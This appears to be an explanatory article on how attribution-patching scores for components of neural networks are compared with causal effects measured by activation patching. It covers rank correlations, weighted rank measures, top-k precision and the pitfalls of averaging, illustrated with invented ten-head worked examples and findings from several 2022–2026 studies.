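# Checking attribution scores against measured causal effects: rank correlation, top-k precision and bootstrap intervals over prompts

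## What is compared when an attribution method is checked against ground truth?

An attribution method gives each internal part of a neural network a score that estimates how much the part contributes to some behaviour of the network. In language models, the parts are usually attention heads, neurons or whole layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, use the scores to decide which parts to study. Most methods compute the scores from gradients, which takes little compute. Researchers can also measure a part's effect directly by changing the part, running the model again and observing how the output changes. This is slow because each part needs its own run, but it gives researchers measured effects to compare with the scores.

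The same attribution method can rank layers accurately in one model and poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied one gradient method to the layers of two models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions. In GR00T N1.7, the gradient scores and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.972, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.097, so ranking the layers by gradient score alone would have given an order almost unrelated to their measured effects.

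### Components, prompt pairs and output metrics

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common practice task in this literature and a convenient way to learn the terms. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". A competent model continues with "Mary", the person who receives the bag. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right continuation to "John". The original sentence is the clean prompt, the altered one is the corrupted prompt, and together they make a prompt pair. Both are in English, contain the same two names and call for a name at the end. The parts of the model that process these shared features should behave alike on both prompts, so a difference between the two runs has to do with who gives and who receives.

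Which components the comparison can detect depends on how the prompt is corrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several corruptions of an IOI sentence. Swapping the two names throughout changes the correct name but keeps it in second position, so this corruption detects components that carry the name but not those that carry its position. Changing only the repeated name changes both the correct name and its position. In *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the corrupted prompt replaces the second Michael with a third name, Ashley, so no name is repeated.

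A language model's raw output is a list of logits, one score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Measuring a change in the output requires reducing this list to a single number, the output metric. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda favours it because the subtraction cancels the effect of parts of the model that raise both names equally, and because the difference is a roughly linear function of the model's last internal state. Kramár and colleagues instead used the negative log probability of the right word. They note that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer is subtracted, that a prompt may have several plausible wrong answers, and that the metric's linearity might favour the gradient method.

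Components are the parts of a model that receive scores, and the analyst chooses how large they are. Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which attention heads carry information from one token position to another and neurons transform it at each position. The analyst can score a layer, a head, a neuron, or an edge, which is a connection from one part's output to another part. Kramár and colleagues split each head into four pieces and counted every token position separately. This gives Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, 2.7 billion neuron components for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

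### Measuring an effect and estimating it

Activation patching measures the effect of one component. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the component's activation, the vector of numbers that it puts out. Then run the model on the clean prompt, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, and let all later layers recompute. Read off the output metric and subtract its value on the ordinary clean run. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the result as

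Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Here a is the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, a + δ is its activation on the other prompt, and M is the output metric as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the input held constant. If the patch lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.0, Δ is −2.0. This Δ is the reference effect, or "ground truth" in the literature. It applies to one particular intervention, and a different corrupted prompt would give a different Δ.

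The minus sign means that the head helps, since losing its clean activation hurts the right answer. Patching can also run from the clean prompt into the corrupted run, in which case a helpful head raises the metric. Nanda patches from clean to corrupted, while Kramár and colleagues mainly patch from corrupted to clean. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one of them on the clean run changes nothing because the other still produces it, but restoring one on the corrupted run brings the answer back. A score can be meaningfully compared with a reference effect only if both use the same patching direction.

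Attribution patching estimates Δ without intervening. It takes the gradient ∇M, which gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation, and multiplies it by the change δ, number by number. The sum is the score:

g = ∇M · δ.

Suppose a head's activation has only two entries, the corruption changes them by 1.0 and −0.5, and the corresponding gradient entries are −2.0 and −0.4. Then g = −2.0 + 0.2 = −1.8. If the measured effect Δ is −2.0, the error, Δ − g, is −0.2. The estimate would be exact if the metric changed linearly from a to a + δ, so the error comes from the metric's curvature along that path.

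Attribution patching takes less compute than activation patching because a single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, yields ∇M for every component at once. For one prompt pair, it needs two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many components there are. Activation patching needs the two ordinary runs plus one more forward pass for each component. For GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads, patching every head on 120 prompt pairs takes 120 × 146 = 17,520 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of 480.

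The difference in compute grows when the components are finer. Nanda's estimate is for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads by his formula. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold difference. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible analyst would first patch each head at all positions together, then test individual positions only for the heads that mattered.

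*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same saving for edges, where a small constant number of forward–backward passes replaces a number of forward passes that grows with the number of edges. Kramár and colleagues point out that scoring edges also requires a dot product between the two ends of each edge, and that even in Pythia 2.8B, a model of modest size, these products already take more compute than the quantities that go into them.

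The compute needed to measure exact effects also limits where ground truth is available. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count two forward passes per edge and prompt for exact effects, and computed them only in GPT-2 Small. Kramár and colleagues ran many of their comparisons on a single prompt pair, largely because ground truth is easier to get there. Reference effects are most plentiful for small models and few prompts, where there is little need for an approximation.

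In practice, analysts use the two procedures together. Kramár and colleagues propose attribution patching as a filter, where the analyst scores every component and then patches them one at a time, starting with the largest score. An inflated score leads to one wasted measurement. A tiny score for a component with a large effect is worse, because the analyst stops before reaching that component. Nanda also considers such false negatives the more serious error.

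### Two tables of numbers

For P prompt pairs and N components, activation patching fills a table of P rows and N columns, in which the entry Δₚᵢ is the reference effect of component i on prompt pair p. Attribution patching fills a table of the same shape with the scores gₚᵢ. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses this notation and calls the difference eₚᵢ = Δₚᵢ − gₚᵢ the residual. A different attribution method would change the scores but not the reference effects.

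One way to summarize the P × N cells is to compare each row of scores with the matching row of reference effects, then average the results over prompt pairs. Another is to average each column first, then compare the N mean scores with the N mean effects. The two methods can give very different results. If a component's residual is +0.5 on one prompt and −0.5 on another, the score is off by 0.5 both times, but the mean score is exactly right. Zhang and colleagues report the error on individual prompts and the error of dataset averages separately. Averaging does not always correct a poor estimate, and the errors that remained after averaging in their experiments mostly had the same sign.

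Finding out how a model handled one particular sentence requires the comparison by rows. A claim about "the IOI heads" of a model depends on column means, so one has to ask which prompts those means are supposed to cover.

Measuring agreement on the prompts tested requires no statistical inference. Anyone who recomputes the two tables being compared with the same model, prompts and metric should get the same figure, apart from rounding. But most readers take a figure from 50 IOI prompts as a statement about IOI prompts in general. Méloux and colleagues define the quantity of interest as a component's mean effect over the whole distribution of prompt pairs, and treat the mean over a finite dataset as an estimate of it.

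The precision of an estimated mean effect depends on how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If the prompts are independent draws, a reference effect averaged over 10 of them then has a standard error of about 16 per cent of its value, and one averaged over 120 has a standard error of about 5 per cent, before any error from the attribution method. The gradient scores varied even more, with standard deviations that often exceeded their means.

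An author also has to state which population a claim concerns. Kramár and colleagues built their IOI set by putting six first names into one sentence template in every possible arrangement, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 prompt pairs. If the population is these six names in this template, the set is complete and its column means are the population means. If the population is IOI sentences in English, the set amounts to one sentence with the names changed and supports only a weak conclusion.

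A population average can also hide effects that occur only on some prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components with a real effect only for particular prompts, such as those with a certain name. Averaged over 120 pairs, such a component almost disappears from the reference effects. That may be right for an account of the task in general, but it removes information that would help someone explain why the model failed on one name.

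### Signs, and when to drop them

Some heads push the model towards the right name, while others, known in the IOI literature as negative name movers, push against it. Ranking heads by signed effect puts the helpful ones at the top and the negative name movers at the bottom. If heads are ranked by magnitude instead, the negative name movers also come near the top, because their effects are large. Nanda mentions both ways of picking the top components. Either is acceptable, but comparing scores ranked by magnitude with reference effects ranked by sign is not very informative.

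With more than one prompt, the analyst also has to decide whether to drop the sign before averaging or after. Consider three heads on two prompt pairs, with exact effects throughout:

| Head | Effect on pair 1 | Effect on pair 2 | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Y | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
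| Z | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Y ranks first by signed mean, Z by the absolute value of the mean, and X by the mean of the absolute values. The table contains no measurement error or approximation, so the three rankings differ only because the formulas differ.

Published comparisons do not always treat the two tables alike. Kramár and colleagues define the contribution of a component as |E[I]|, where I is its effect on one prompt pair and E is the average over pairs. Their estimate is E|Î|, where Î is the gradient score for one pair, so the absolute value is taken before averaging. For head X the target is 0 and the estimate is 1, even if the gradient gets both effects exactly right.

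They deliberately took absolute values before averaging the scores. Suppose a head's true effects on two prompts are +1.0 and −0.6, so the absolute value of their mean is 0.2, and its scores are slightly off at +0.8 and −0.8. Averaging the signed scores gives 0, which drops the head to the bottom of the list. Averaging their absolute values gives 0.8, which is too high but keeps the head on the shortlist, where a later measurement can correct the figure. This is sensible for a search that ends in verification. It is a less clean test of the approximation, because a poor match may come from bad gradients or merely from taking absolute values at different stages.

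One can measure how much room there is for such a mismatch. Kramár and colleagues define the cancellation ratio of a component as

r = 1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|,

with both sums running over the prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely, as they do for head X. Rearranging the formula shows that the absolute value of the mean equals (1 − r) times the mean of the absolute values. In the example with effects of +1.0 and −0.6, r is 0.75 and the mean of the absolute values is 0.8, which gives back 0.2. If r were the same for every component (and below 1), both summaries would produce the same ranking. They part where some components cancel more than others. Kramár and colleagues report that cancellation happens frequently across prompts, but they did not quantify how many false negatives their order of averaging prevents.

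The safest practice is to summarise both tables the same way and state how. A study that aims to test the search procedure as people use it can still compare E|Î| with |E[I]|, as long as it tells the reader that the result reflects the averaging as well as the gradients.

### Ten heads, two methods

Suppose a model has ten heads, A to J, and someone has patched each one on a set of prompt pairs. Two attribution methods have scored the same heads on the same pairs. The figures below are invented. All are absolute values, and every column uses the same order of averaging.

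| Head | Reference effect | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| F | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| I | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| J | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Heads A, B and C account for 4.00 of a total effect of 4.36, and the other seven account for the remaining 0.36. Method 1 ranks A, B and C correctly, though its scores for them are somewhat low. It ranks the other seven in reverse order, so J, the weakest head, scores higher than D. Method 2 gives nine heads scores that are close to their measured effects and in the right order. Its one serious error is on A, the strongest head in the model, which it scores at 0.09 when the measured effect is 2.00.

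## What does rank correlation show, and what does it leave out?

Although Method 2 misses head A, its scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the reference effects, compared with 0.32 for Method 1. Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, is higher for Method 1 (0.99) than for Method 2 (0.48).

### Five measures of agreement

Let gᵢ be the score of component i and Δᵢ its reference effect, with n components in all and means ḡ and Δ̄. Pearson's coefficient is

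r = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(Δᵢ − Δ̄) / √[Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² · Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)²].

It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one.

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks. Sort each column, replace every value with its position, and correlate the positions. If no values are tied, this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between component i's two ranks.

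Kendall's tau compares components two at a time. A pair is concordant if both columns put the same member first, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Both rank coefficients run from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Negative values do occur. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a mean Spearman correlation of −0.256 between a linear attribution and patching effects in one reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

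The regression slope and the mean absolute error depend on the units of the scores. The slope, Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(Δᵢ − Δ̄) / Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)², is the rise in reference effect that goes with one extra unit of score. The mean absolute error is the average of |gᵢ − Δᵢ|. For the ten heads, the five measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 | Changes to the scores that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
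| Spearman's ρ | 0.32 | 0.93 | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Kendall's τ | 0.07 | 0.87 | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0.48 | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
| Slope | 1.29 | 0.88 | Adding a constant |
| Mean absolute error | 0.11 | 0.21 | None in general |

A slope near 1 does not by itself mean that a method's scores predict effects accurately. Method 2's slope of 0.88 is closer to the ideal of 1 than Method 1's 1.29, but its points are scattered far from the line. Head A's true effect is 2.00. Correcting the scores with the fitted lines would give a prediction of 1.91 from Method 1 and 0.31 from Method 2.

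Mean absolute error depends heavily on how many negligible components the analyst includes. Method 2's errors add up to 2.08, nearly all from head A, and average 0.21 over the ten heads. If the model had another 134 heads with no effect and a score of zero, the average would fall to 0.014, but the method would still miss head A.

### Why the two methods change places

The ranks show where each method loses agreement:

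| Head | Reference rank | Method 1 rank | d² | Method 2 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| G | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| I | 9 | 5 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| J | 10 | 4 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 112 | | 12 |

For Method 1, ρ = 1 − 6 × 112/990 = 0.32. Heads D to J, whose effects lie between 0.01 and 0.10, account for all of the loss. Kendall's tau is lower still because those seven heads form 21 of the 45 pairs, all discordant. For Method 2, ρ = 1 − 6 × 12/990 = 0.93. Head A drops three places because only three heads have scores above 0.09. The error of 1.91 in A's score therefore lowers ρ less than swapping D and J, whose effects differ by 0.09.

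Pearson's coefficient uses distances from the mean, so the three large heads, which are far from it, affect the result strongly. Correcting the order of Method 1's seven small heads would raise Pearson from 0.994 to 0.998 and Spearman from 0.32 to 1. Leaving head A out of Method 2's list raises Pearson from 0.48 to above 0.999, but Spearman only from 0.93 to 1.

The imbalance grows with the number of components. Suppose that 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads matter. A method that ranks those 10 perfectly and the other 134 at random has an expected Spearman correlation of 0.19 and an expected tau of 0.13. A second method that orders 143 heads perfectly but puts the strongest head last has a Spearman correlation of 0.96 and a tau of 0.97. An analyst who patches heads from the top of the list would do far better with the first method.

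### What ranks are good for

Rank correlation is most useful when attribution scores and measured effects have different units or a curved relation. Many attribution scores do not estimate a change in the output metric, so their mean absolute error is not meaningful. A score may also rise with the true effect but flatten out, as Method 1's does when it understates C by an eighth, B by a sixth and A by a quarter. If a method's scores were the logarithms of the ten reference effects, Spearman and Kendall would both be 1, while Pearson would be 0.90. Those scores would be sufficient for someone who only needs to know what to patch first.

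A difference in scale alone is a weaker reason to use ranks, because multiplying one column by three changes neither the rank correlation nor the Pearson correlation. Ranks become necessary only when the relation is nonlinear. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) cites scale in support of rank correlation, because GPT-4.1's outputs in its data exceed 30 in absolute value while those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stay below 10.

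Ranks also limit the influence of extreme values, which helps when those values are artefacts. Chlenski and colleagues measured how much a model's answer changes when they delete part of its prompt. Some commercial models return probabilities only for their most likely words, so the probability of one answer was sometimes missing. As a check, the researchers filled each gap with a value just beyond the most extreme one observed for that model. In GPT-4.1, the filled values made up 15 per cent of the data but 81 per cent of the variance. Among pairs of models available only through a provider's interface, filling the gaps lowered the median squared Pearson correlation from 0.521 to 0.133. Ranks would have limited the effect of each filled value on the correlation, but would not have supplied the missing data.

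Head A is also an extreme value, but a real one, and it is the most important fact about the model. A formula cannot separate it from an artefact, but a scatter plot of scores against reference effects, which takes one line of code, usually shows the difference.

### Ties

Spearman's correlation usually gives tied components the average of the ranks they occupy, so three components tied for places 4 to 6 all get rank 5. Kendall's tau has two standard versions. Tau-a counts a tied pair as neither concordant (C) nor discordant (D) and divides C − D by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Tau-b instead divides C − D by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two columns. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that tau-a is the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties and suits a comparison with a reference ranking. Tau-b corrects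 for the information lost to ties and suits a comparison of two rankings when neither is the reference.

Activation patching can produce many exact zeros. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations before the first altered word are identical on the clean and corrupted prompts. At those positions δ is zero, so the score and the reference effect are too. In Nanda's sentence about John and Mary, 9 of the 14 positions come before the altered word, if each word and the comma is one token.

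Including such components can make a poor ranking look excellent. Suppose 18 of them, each with a score and an effect of zero, are added to the ten heads, which keeps the ratio of 9 to 5. Method 1's Spearman correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.96, its tau-a from 0.07 to 0.48, and its tau-b from 0.07 to 0.81, although the method itself has not improved. The extra components necessarily agree with their reference effects, so the analyst should remove them before computing any metrics.

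Breaking the ties by an arbitrary rule makes the problem worse. Corsi and Urbano found that sorting tied search results by document number inflates similarity, because the tied documents then appear in the same order in both lists. Sorting the 18 zeros by their position in the file would likewise raise Method 1's tau to 0.89.

### Near-zero effects in two recent studies

Exact zeros are easy to remove, but most small effects are only close to zero. Chlenski and colleagues investigated whether researchers can explain a closed model's behaviour by studying an open model instead. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, 27,516 deletions in all. They measured the effect of each deletion as the change in log-odds, which is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false". They then correlated the effects between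 models for each of 55 pairs. This comparison uses measured effects on both sides and no gradient scores, but the statistics behave as they would with attribution scores.

The median squared Pearson correlation was 0.451 and the median Spearman correlation was 0.392. The square root of 0.451 is 0.67, so the gap between the two correlations is wider than it looks. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the difference to the many deletions with almost no effect.

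Chlenski and colleagues' best evidence comes from running the same model again. Two runs of GPT-4o on the same prompts and deletions had a Pearson correlation of 0.953 and a Spearman correlation of 0.869. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 0.958 and 0.858. The disagreement came from variation between runs, which disturbed the order more than the large values, as one would expect if many effects lie close together near zero. They did not report repeating the test without the small effects, which would have settled whether those effects lowered the rank correlation.

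Agreement on small effects can also be low without any such noise. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median squared Pearson correlation fell from 0.451 to 0.168. It also fell among the open models, from 0.399 to 0.165, even though their repeat runs gave identical results. Some of the low agreement among small components may therefore reflect real differences rather than noise.

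Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared attribution scores directly with measured effects. They gave two open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, stories about ethical disputes, with and without the user's suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to edit the model's activations at every token so that the model's predictions on one prompt would match its predictions on the other, with the response text held fixed. They treated each token's edit as a component and scored it with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the path from no edit to the full edit. To measure an edit's effect, they removed it and recorded how far the predictions moved from their target.

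For each response, they measured only ten edits, the five with the largest scores in absolute value and five others chosen at random, and computed Spearman's coefficient over those ten. The median across responses was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients improved the correlation, though less for DeepSeek. RelP, another gradient-based method, gave only 0.18 and 0.16.

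Ten edits chosen in this way make an easier test than ten chosen at random, because half come from the top of the list. If the top five all have larger effects than the random five, but the scores order neither group better than chance, the expected Spearman correlation is still 0.76, above both reported medians. The results support the researchers' conclusion that high-scoring edits tend to matter more than random ones. They provide little evidence about whether the scores can order the high-scoring edits among themselves.

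For ten responses, Im and colleagues also measured the edit at every token, and the correlations were lower. They suspect this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise affects their order more. That is plausible but untested. The response is fixed, so the measurement involves no random sampling. The noise would have to be either numerical rounding or error in the gradient estimate, and error in the gradient estimate is a fault of the method.

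### Which components and prompts go into the coefficient

Choosing components from a narrower or wider range of effects changes the coefficient even if the scores stay the same. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, which also accounts for how important the linking pages are. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.75 over all pages, but 0.31 among pages with only one or two incoming links. In the ten-head example, Method 1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.32 over all heads and −1 over the weakest seven. Two studies that measure different sets of components can therefore report different coefficients for equally good scores.

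Pooling groups of components can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose that three heads in an early layer have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that three heads in a late layer have the same values plus 1. Within each layer, the scores rank the heads in the reverse order of their effects, so the Spearman correlation is −1. Over all six heads, the Spearman correlation is +0.54 and the Pearson correlation is 0.95, because the late layer has both higher scores and larger effects. If the scores instead rank the heads correctly within each layer, but every early-layer score is higher than every late-layer score, the Spearman correlation is +1 within each layer and −0.54 overall.

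The same happens with real data when the prompts fall into groups by correct answer. Chlenski and colleagues also compared the models' final answers, using the questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. The median squared Pearson correlation between the two models' log-odds was 0.883 across all these questions, but only 0.214 among those with the answer "true" and 0.197 among those with the answer "false". Nearly all of the pooled correlation arose because both models said "true" to one group and "false" to the other.

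Pooling hid a correlation elsewhere in their data. Across all deletions, how far a deletion moved one model's internal state explained 11 per cent of the variance in how much it changed another model's answer. When only deletions of sentences from the passage were counted, it explained 43 per cent. Deleting an instruction at the start of the prompt moved the internal state a long way but hardly changed the answer, and these deletions masked the relation among the others. Spearman's coefficient over the full set was 0.489, a hint that Pearson's coefficient had not captured the full relation.

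Differences between prompts had little effect on the correlation in that study. Spearman correlations computed within each prompt and then averaged had a median of 0.406 across pairs of models, close to the pooled correlation of 0.392. But this has to be checked in each study, and neither figure measures the correlation between the mean scores and the mean effects.

Averaging the correlations from each prompt can give a different result from correlating the averaged scores with the averaged effects. For example, suppose three heads have effects of 3, 2 and 1 on each of two prompts, and their scores are 2, 3 and 1 on the first prompt and 4, 1 and 2 on the second. On each prompt, the scores put one pair of neighbouring heads in the wrong order, so both Spearman correlations are 0.5, and so is their average. The averaged scores are 3, 2 and 1.5, which is the right order, so their correlation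 with the averaged effects is 1.

Averaging over prompts can also turn agreement into disagreement. Suppose head P has an effect of 10 and a score of 1 on the first prompt, while head Q has zero for both. On the second prompt, P has zero for both, and Q has an effect of 1 and a score of 10. Effects and scores rank the heads in the same order on each prompt. After averaging, P has the larger effect but Q has the larger score, so the correlation is −1. The average of per-prompt correlations gives every prompt the same weight, whereas the correlation of averages gives more weight to prompts with large values. Readers therefore can't fully interpret a reported Spearman correlation of 0.8 without knowing which of the two it is.

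### Giving the top of the list more weight

Researchers who compare search engines have long faced the problem that order in the tail matters little, and they have devised coefficients that count errors near the top more heavily. Vigna's weighted tau weights each pair before adding up the concordant and discordant pairs. In the version he prefers, the weight is the sum of 1/rank for the two members, so the pair in first and second place has a weight of 1.5 and the pair in ninth and tenth place has a weight of 0.21. When one column is the reference, its ranks can set the weights.

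In his Wikipedia data, weighting raises the tau between the rankings by incoming links and by PageRank from 0.75 to 0.95, and their top 20 pages are nearly the same. Closeness and harmonic centrality, two measures of how central a page is, have an ordinary tau of 0.92 but a weighted tau of only 0.28. They agree almost exactly on 89 per cent of pages, but closeness puts nearly isolated pages at the top, and the two top 20 lists have no page in common. Method 2's high coefficients arise in much the same way as that 0.92.

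*Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) points out that, in a long list, a swap between a top and a low rank can count for very little if the two weights are multiplied. With 144 heads, the product of the weights is 1/144 for first and last place, less than the 1/110 for tenth and eleventh. Multiplying would therefore almost ignore a false negative such as a strong head at the bottom of the list. Adding the weights avoids this problem, because the sum is 1.007 for first and last place and only 0.19 for tenth and eleventh.

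Spearman's coefficient also has weighted forms. One replaces each rank i with its Savage score, the sum 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n, and then takes Pearson's coefficient. Savage scores are farther apart at the top ranks than at the bottom ones. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) describes another form that replaces rank i with wⁱ, where w is between 0 and 1.

Rank-biased overlap compares the tops of the two lists at every depth. At depth d, the agreement A_d is the share of the first d items that the lists have in common. The measure is a weighted average of these shares,

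RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d,

summed over all depths, with p between 0 and 1. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) interprets p as the patience of someone reading search results. For attribution, one can imagine an analyst who patches components from the top and, after each one, continues with probability p. On average such an analyst patches 1/(1 − p) components, which is ten for p = 0.9 and two for p = 0.5. Vigna notes that rank-biased overlap is not a correlation, since it has no fixed minimum for a reversed list. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 does not mean the same as a correlation of 0.5.

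Applied to the ten heads, with weights taken from the reference ranks for the two weighted taus, these measures do not agree on the better method:

| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, equal weights | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Tau, weights from 1/rank | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tau, weights from 1/rank² | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Pearson on Savage scores | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
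| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Method 2 still wins when the weights fall as 1/rank, but Method 1 wins when they fall as 1/rank². Weights can also be too steep. On Vigna's Wikipedia data, 1/rank² weights gave a coefficient of 1.00 between incoming links and each of three other measures, so the coefficient no longer distinguished them. Logarithmic weights, which fall very slowly, gave almost the same results as ordinary tau. Analysts who try several weights after seeing the results can probably find one that favours either method, so they should choose the weights beforehand, based on how many components they intend to examine.

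These measures also assume that a list has one important end, but a ranking by signed effect has two, the most positive effects and the most negative. Ranking by magnitude solves this, but then a score of +2 for an effect of −2 counts as perfect, so the analyst has to check the signs separately. The choice can change a result substantially. In the data of Chlenski and colleagues, one model's attention to a segment explained 0.2 per cent of the variance in the signed effect of deleting that segment from another model's prompt, but 20 per cent of the variance in the effect's size.

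Even a well-chosen weight depends only on rank. Head A ranks one place above head B whether their effects are 2.00 and 1.20 or 1.21 and 1.20. If fifty components in a model have nearly equal effects, a top-weighted measure heavily penalises a method for confusing the first with the fiftieth, even though patching either has about the same effect. In the ten-head example, A's effect is clearly larger than B's, and Method 2 leaves A out of its top three, which are B, C and D.

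## What does top-k precision show, and how should k be chosen?

An analyst who can afford to patch only three of the ten heads has no use for the order of the other seven. The useful question is whether the three highest scores belong to the three heads with the largest effects. Method 1 selects A, B and C, which are those heads. Method 2 selects B, C and D. Top-k precision counts the matches. If S is the set of the k highest-scored components and T the set of the k components with the largest reference effects,

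p = |S ∩ T| / k.

At k = 3, Method 1 has a precision of 3/3 and Method 2 has 2/3.

A precision of 2/3 shows that one head is missing, but not which one. Captured effect takes this into account by dividing the summed reference effect of the selected components by that of the true top k. Method 2 selects heads B, C and D, which have a combined effect of 2.1, against 4.0 for A, B and C, so it captures 2.1/4.0 = 0.53. If it had missed C instead and selected A, B and D, its precision would still be 2/3, but it would capture 3.3/4.0 = 0.83.

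### Precision, recall and the choice of reference set

Precision is normally the number of relevant items selected divided by the total number selected, and recall is the same count divided by the total number of relevant items. In top-k precision both denominators are k, so precision and recall are equal. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter on search engines, calls this case R-precision. In attribution studies, "top-k overlap", "head recovery" and "recall of the ten largest effects" usually refer to the same number.

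The equality no longer holds if the analyst defines relevance by a fixed effect size. Suppose a head is relevant if its effect is at least 0.5. Then A, B and C are relevant whatever k is. Both methods have all three among their five highest scores, so at k = 5 both have a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/5, the best any method could achieve. For top-5 precision, the reference set also includes D and E. Method 2 then scores 5/5, while Method 1 still scores 3/5 because it selects J and I instead of D and E.

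A threshold is appropriate when the analyst knows how large an effect has to be to matter. But the number of relevant heads then varies from prompt to prompt, and precision at a fixed k varies with it. In a Stanford NLP example with only eight relevant items, even a perfect ranking has a precision of 0.4 at k = 20. According to the chapter that gives this example, precision at k averages badly for this reason. Taking the top k heads from both the attribution scores and the measured effects avoids this problem, but on a prompt where only three heads have a meaningful effect, the reference top ten includes seven heads with negligible effects.

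Some studies instead measure how much of a published circuit a method recovers. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They found it mainly by path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to a chosen later part of the model. Activation patching lets the change pass through everything downstream, so the two procedures can identify different heads as important.

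Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backup heads, which do not normally move the right name to the output but take over when the researchers disable the heads that do. Patching a backup head on its own may therefore have little effect. If all eight fell outside the top 26 by measured effect, a method that reproduced every measured effect exactly would recover at most 18 of the 26 heads, or 69 per cent. So low recall of a circuit is weak evidence that a method approximates the measured effects badly. The list of heads is also not entirely settled, since Zhang and Wang cite the same paper but mark 23 heads as the known circuit.

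Other fields often report overlap as the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. Two sets of k components with pk members in common have a union of 2k − pk, so

J = p/(2 − p).

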